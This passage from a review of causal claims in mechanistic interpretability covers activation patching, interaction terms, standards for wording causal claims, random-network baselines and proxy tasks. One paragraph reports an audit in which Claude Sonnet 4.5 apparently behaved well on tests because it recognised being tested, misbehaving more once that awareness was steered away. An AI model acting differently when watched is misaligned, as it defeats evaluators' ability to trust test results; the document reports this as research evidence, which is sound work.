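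These percentages apply to idealised connections in which each site's output is a linear function of the earlier ones, plus a constant. If the connection is a normalisation step, the simplest undetectable term has degree five. For a softmax with two inputs, every polynomial term is detectable.

Statisticians who design experiments say that two hypotheses are aliased if they agree at every point the experiment covers. Some also call this confounding, as in Giovanni Pistone and Henry Wynn's 1996 paper *Generalised confounding with Gröbner bases*. This differs from confounding by a common cause because the measurements are correct but the interaction can't be identified from them.

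In trained models, the outputs scatter around the line, so single-site patching provides at least some evidence about every cubic term. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, each with a pair of attention layers. They estimated the hidden term from the connection between the layers, then measured its size in the states reached by patching one layer at a time and by patching both together. In 171 of the 185 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when they patched both. This measures how visible such an interaction would be, but doesn't show whether the models contain one. Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and many of the runs share prompts.

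### Testing an interaction directly

To find out whether an interaction is present, Kadu and colleagues went back to the name task in GPT-2 small. They paired four heads that pass on which name to avoid with the three name movers, and asked whether a name mover's effect stays the same when the earlier head changes. Let Y(u, v) be the score gap when the earlier head outputs u and the name mover outputs v, with 0 for the clean value. The change in the name mover's effect is

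Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

This has the same form as the interaction between a component and its bypass, but it involves only two heads. Patching one head at a time does not generally produce the first two terms.

In the median run, the change was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, measured as a root mean square over 256 combinations of outputs. The largest change for any single combination had a median of 17.4% across runs. A preregistered test on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates. A comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of the changes there were too small to distinguish reliably from rounding error. Kadu and colleagues therefore describe the overall result as exploratory.

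Kadu and colleagues' result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in the same circuit, including 1.236 for head 8.6, because the experiments measure different things. Heads such as 8.6 are thought to work mainly by changing what the name movers attend to, and so what they write. Kadu and colleagues excluded this route by setting the name mover's output themselves. Their result shows that the two outputs, once produced, combine almost additively, but one head's output could still depend strongly on the other's.

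Single-patch data could not have replaced this experiment. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to such data and used it to predict the change, its median error was 7.45, compared with 0.010 for predicting no change.

### Why adjustment leaves the interaction in place

Confounding and interaction can each occur without the other. In the invented network, where y = b, unit a is confounded because political prompts tend to be rude, but there is no interaction because a has no effect whatever the value of b. If instead y = a AND b, and a and b are independent and each equal to 1 on half the prompts, the mean of y is 0.5 when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. Forcing a to each value gives the same two means, so a is unconfounded. But a and b interact, because the effect of a is 1 on the half of the prompts where b = 1 and 0 on the rest.

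If a and b instead agreed on 80% of prompts, as they do in the invented network, the association between a and y would rise to 0.8. Backdoor adjustment for b would correctly bring it back to 0.5 by averaging an effect of 1 among prompts with b = 1 and an effect of 0 among prompts with b = 0. Adjustment changes how much weight each context receives, but the effect still depends on b, and no single prompt has an effect of 0.5.

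Joint interventions can measure the effect in each context. Testing two components takes only four runs for each pair of prompts, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of components. The effect of patching a set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more, and the 26 heads of the name circuit have about 67 million such subsets. Researchers therefore must choose which groups to test, as Kevin Wang and others did when they disabled the three name movers together.

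A joint intervention also tests only the combinations the researcher chooses. In the copying example, the terms p(q − p) and pq give the same interaction at every combination of p and q, although single patches can detect only the second. Measuring the interaction therefore shows how far the two effects are from additive, but not which formula the network uses. Many of the combinations tested are also states that no prompt produces, so a large interaction may come from a pathway that is normally inactive.

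## How interpretability papers state causal claims

Researchers can describe a patching result with a narrow claim, such as "replacing this head's output lowered the score on these prompts", or a broader one, such as "this head is the mechanism". Critics argue that interpretability papers too often make the broader claim. Two position papers from 2026 try to measure how often this happens and propose rules for wording causal claims.

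### Three levels of claim

In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues sort claims into Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless a jailbreak prompt gets around the refusal.

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
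| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one jailbroken prompt, which change to the activation would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run | The same change works on other prompts |

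Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues also want papers to specify three things. The estimand is the exact quantity to be measured, the intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim covers, and the equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For a steering vector v, the estimand might be the average change in the refusal rate, the intervention class might be adding multiples of v at one layer, and the equivalence class might be all the vectors that would have produced the same change. A researcher who has written down the equivalence class is less likely to call v "the model's refusal variable".

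Counterfactuals, the third level, cause less trouble in a network than Joshi and colleagues suggest. In most sciences they are the hardest level to reach. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls them unobservable by definition, and even a complete set of trials can leave them undetermined, as in the AZT example.

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring the background conditions of the actual run, changing the variable, and recomputing under the same conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step. But for a unit in a single forward pass, the only background condition is the prompt, which the researcher already has. Running the same prompt again with the unit changed therefore gives the exact counterfactual output. Their argument does apply to features, because the researcher must say what stays fixed, and to sampled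 replies, which also depend on the sampler's noise. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

Going from "this edit caused a refusal" to "this is how the model refuses" is the harder step, because other edits might also have caused a refusal. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem of identification, which can arise at any level.

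Papers can also overstate causal claims about chains of effects. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. Suppose unit p is 0 or 1, a later unit is q = p + 1, and the output is 1 if q is positive and 0 otherwise. Changing p changes q, and setting q to zero changes the output, but switching p between 0 and 1 never changes the output. So patches showing that p affects q and that q affects the output do not establish that p affects the output through q.

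### Counting overstated claims

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the level of each claim's method and the level of its wording. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of the scored claims (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these claims were one level too high, typically because they described a patching result as "the circuit". The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a shortage of space does not explain the mismatch.

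The percentage depends heavily on how the annotator reads ordinary words. Treating definite articles and conventional verbs more leniently reduces it to 47.0%. When the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%. Seven language models also classified every claim. Their agreement on wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

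Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent about "encodes", one of the most common verbs. Their instructions for annotators put it at the counterfactual level, while their checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" at the level of association. A probing paper that uses the word is therefore two levels too high according to the instructions, but correct according to the checklist. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures how readers might interpret the language and does not show that the papers' findings are unreliable.

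In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For activation patching, their examples include the assumptions that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway and that the circuit contains all the causal routes to the output. They complain that papers report a validation score, such as the size of a patching effect, instead of stating these assumptions.

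In a first sample of ten papers, none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three did so with caveats. The other two distinguished them, and both were written mainly to criticise existing methods.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts illustrate a problem but don't measure how common it is. A missing heading is also weak evidence that a paper doesn't state its assumptions, because they can appear anywhere in the text.

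Two people independently classified a second sample of 30 papers, using titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Lin and Liu report the pair's agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract but only 0.26 for whether the paper disclosed its assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a validation score for an assumption, depending on how disagreements were resolved.

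Lin and Liu regard the absence of any dedicated section in these 30 papers as their most robust finding. But the coders did not read the main texts, where such a section would be. Lin and Liu also take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. Low agreement could just as easily mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts contain too little information.

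The two studies make it plausible that loose causal language is common in the field, but neither gives a reliable rate or tests whether papers with looser wording are wrong more often.

### Structure in random networks

One way to test a method is to apply it where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for networks with random weights, and shows that a probe on a randomised BERT can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

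The proposed test repeats the analysis on B randomised copies of the network. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

With 100 copies, the results differed by task:

- **Sentiment:** every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
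- **Parts of speech:** only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Locations of places:** the final layers of Pythia-160m predicted latitude and longitude better than copies that kept the trained word vectors but had random later layers. The word vectors alone already explained about 45% of the variance.

Layers with random weights pass on much of the information already in the words, so comparing a probe's accuracy with chance attributes information in the input to the network. The sentiment result does not rule out a contribution from training, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

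Sparse autoencoders raise the same concern. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that, in many settings, the features had similar automated interpretability scores in random and trained transformers. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders for a trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability than those for a random one, but did much better at tasks such as predicting labels from a few features.

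Comparing a trained network with a random one helps test claims about what training produced, but it does not detect confounding. If training makes rudeness easier to decode, a probe that is meant to detect topic but detects rudeness instead can easily score higher on the trained network than on random copies. Results from a random network can also be true. For example, setting one of its units to zero has a real effect on the output, even though training gave that unit no function.

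*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* focuses more on cases where several explanations fit equally well. Its smallest example has two units, A and B, that both copy a binary input X, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A gives the right output for every input when B is set to zero, and so does a circuit containing only B when A is set to zero. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest one doesn't decide between them. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1, which the circuit without A fails to predict. The same test on B rules out the circuit without B, leaving only the circuit with both units.

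### Certifying an average

The conclusion in that example depends on which interventions the researcher tries. Asiaee requires researchers to state the distributions of inputs and interventions, which makes this choice part of the claim. The method, certified interventional fidelity, puts a confidence interval around the resulting average score. Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the numbers look good, which makes ordinary intervals misleading, so Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often they check.

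Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped some of those units' values for their values on another image, in both the original and the simplified network. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the original in 99.0% of trials, and 64 trials were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%, and no simplified network could be certified as reaching 90%. A claim that the simplified network is "faithful" therefore means little unless it states the swap rate.

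Asiaee tested five circuits for the name task in GPT-2 Small, each with 3 to 13 attention heads. Restoring each circuit's clean activations recovered 96–97% of the clean score on average, and all five passed the 90% threshold within 118 trials. The certificate is evidence of recovery, but it doesn't establish which of the five is "the" circuit. The score is capped at 1, so a circuit that overshoots the clean score counts as a complete recovery.

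Asiaee describes the method as a solution to estimation and leaves open whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. A researcher could estimate the effect of a "topic" vector within a very narrow interval and still not know that the vector also contains rudeness.

### Judging methods by usefulness

Some researchers would rather test whether a method helps with a practical problem than debate what it has identified. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describes moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a real goal, and recommend trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first.

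The researchers' main evidence is their own experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, without learning much about whether the features were useful. They learned more from a proxy task, which tested their prediction that probes using a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false.

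Another example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The result was useful to the auditors, but its interpretation depends on whether reducing the model's awareness caused the rise. If the vector also contained something like general caution, subtracting it could have produced bad behaviour that the model would not show outside a test. Comparing the vector's effect with the effects of other vectors of similar strength would help to distinguish these explanations.

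Joshi and colleagues make this objection in general terms. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They say their framework makes such failures predictable, but leave testing its predictions in advance to future work. So far, proxy tasks have a better record of exposing mistakes than the framework does.

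How much causal precision a researcher needs depends on how they will use the finding. In the invented network, where a = T, b = R and y = b, someone who only wants to predict the output could monitor a and be right on 80% of prompts. They need no causal claim as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. If political prompts became mostly polite, so that the attributes agreed on only 20% of prompts, the monitor would be wrong on 80% of them. A developer who deleted a to change the output would have no effect, because y depends only on b.

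### How far the comparison with econometrics goes

Lin and Liu take their proposed standard from econometrics, where papers that claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions behind it. They want interpretability papers to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

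Two standard assumptions in economics are that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome and that no confounding remains after adjustment. When a researcher sets a unit directly, both hold by construction, because separate runs do not influence each other and nothing else determines the unit's value. The researcher also knows the causal diagram in advance, so, as Bleher notes, testing which neurons affect which others would only reproduce the network's architecture.

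Researchers with full access to a network can therefore measure the effect of a specified intervention without the assumptions they would otherwise need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction, arguing that the evidence identifies a component's mediated effect but not that the mechanism resides in that component. The assumptions that Lin and Liu list for interpretability are mostly about claims of this second kind. They concern what to call the component, whether it is the only one, and whether the result extends to other prompts.

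These assumptions are also easier to test than an economist's. A researcher who worries about a dormant pathway can block it and run the network again, but no one could detect an unrecorded risk factor from Hernán and Robins's transplant data. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues, who tested whether sparse autoencoders find a fixed set of features by moving features between autoencoders of different sizes. About a third of the features in the larger autoencoder were absent from the smaller one. When such a test is easy to run, running it is better than stating an assumption.

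The comparison with econometrics is much closer when researchers work only from recordings, as Fotouhi and colleagues did with toxic prompts, or use a network's activations to adjust for a patient's illness. They then need to argue explicitly that no confounding remains. For direct interventions, a more useful disclosure would list the variables, the replacement value, what stays fixed, the prompts, and the alternative explanations tested. Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure sections could become boilerplate, and offer no evidence that disclosure has reduced errors in economics.

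### Rewriting one loose sentence

Suppose a researcher computes a rudeness direction for the invented network by subtracting the mean activation of polite prompts from that of rude prompts, which gives (0.6, 1). A colleague objects that "this direction is confounded by topic". The objection could mean at least five things, and each requires a different experiment.

| Precise claim | Experiment | Result |
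|---|---|---|
| The correlation between topic and rudeness in the data changed the fitted direction | Fit the direction separately within each topic | True: it becomes (0, 1) |
| The feature's association with the output differs from its effect | Compare the slope of y across prompts with the change in y after adding the vector | True: 0.89 and 1 |
| Steering changes the output partly through the topic unit | Add the vector, then return a to its original value | False: y rises by 1 either way |
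| The effect of steering depends on the topic | Steer political and other prompts separately | False: y rises by 1 in both groups |
| The data cannot separate rudeness from topic | Look for prompts that differ in only one of them | False: all four combinations occur |

In the second row, the feature is the activation's component along the vector, scaled so that adding the vector raises the feature by one and leaves everything orthogonal to the vector unchanged. Here confounding makes the association smaller than the effect, though in other cases it can make the association larger.

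Small changes to the example would make some of the false claims true. If the output were y = a + b, the third claim would be true, because steering would raise y by 1.6, or by 1 after the researcher reset a. The fifth claim would be true if every political prompt were rude and every other prompt polite. Joshi and colleagues describe the same difficulty, in which a feature fits the labels "honesty" and "formality" equally well because the honest examples are also the formal ones.
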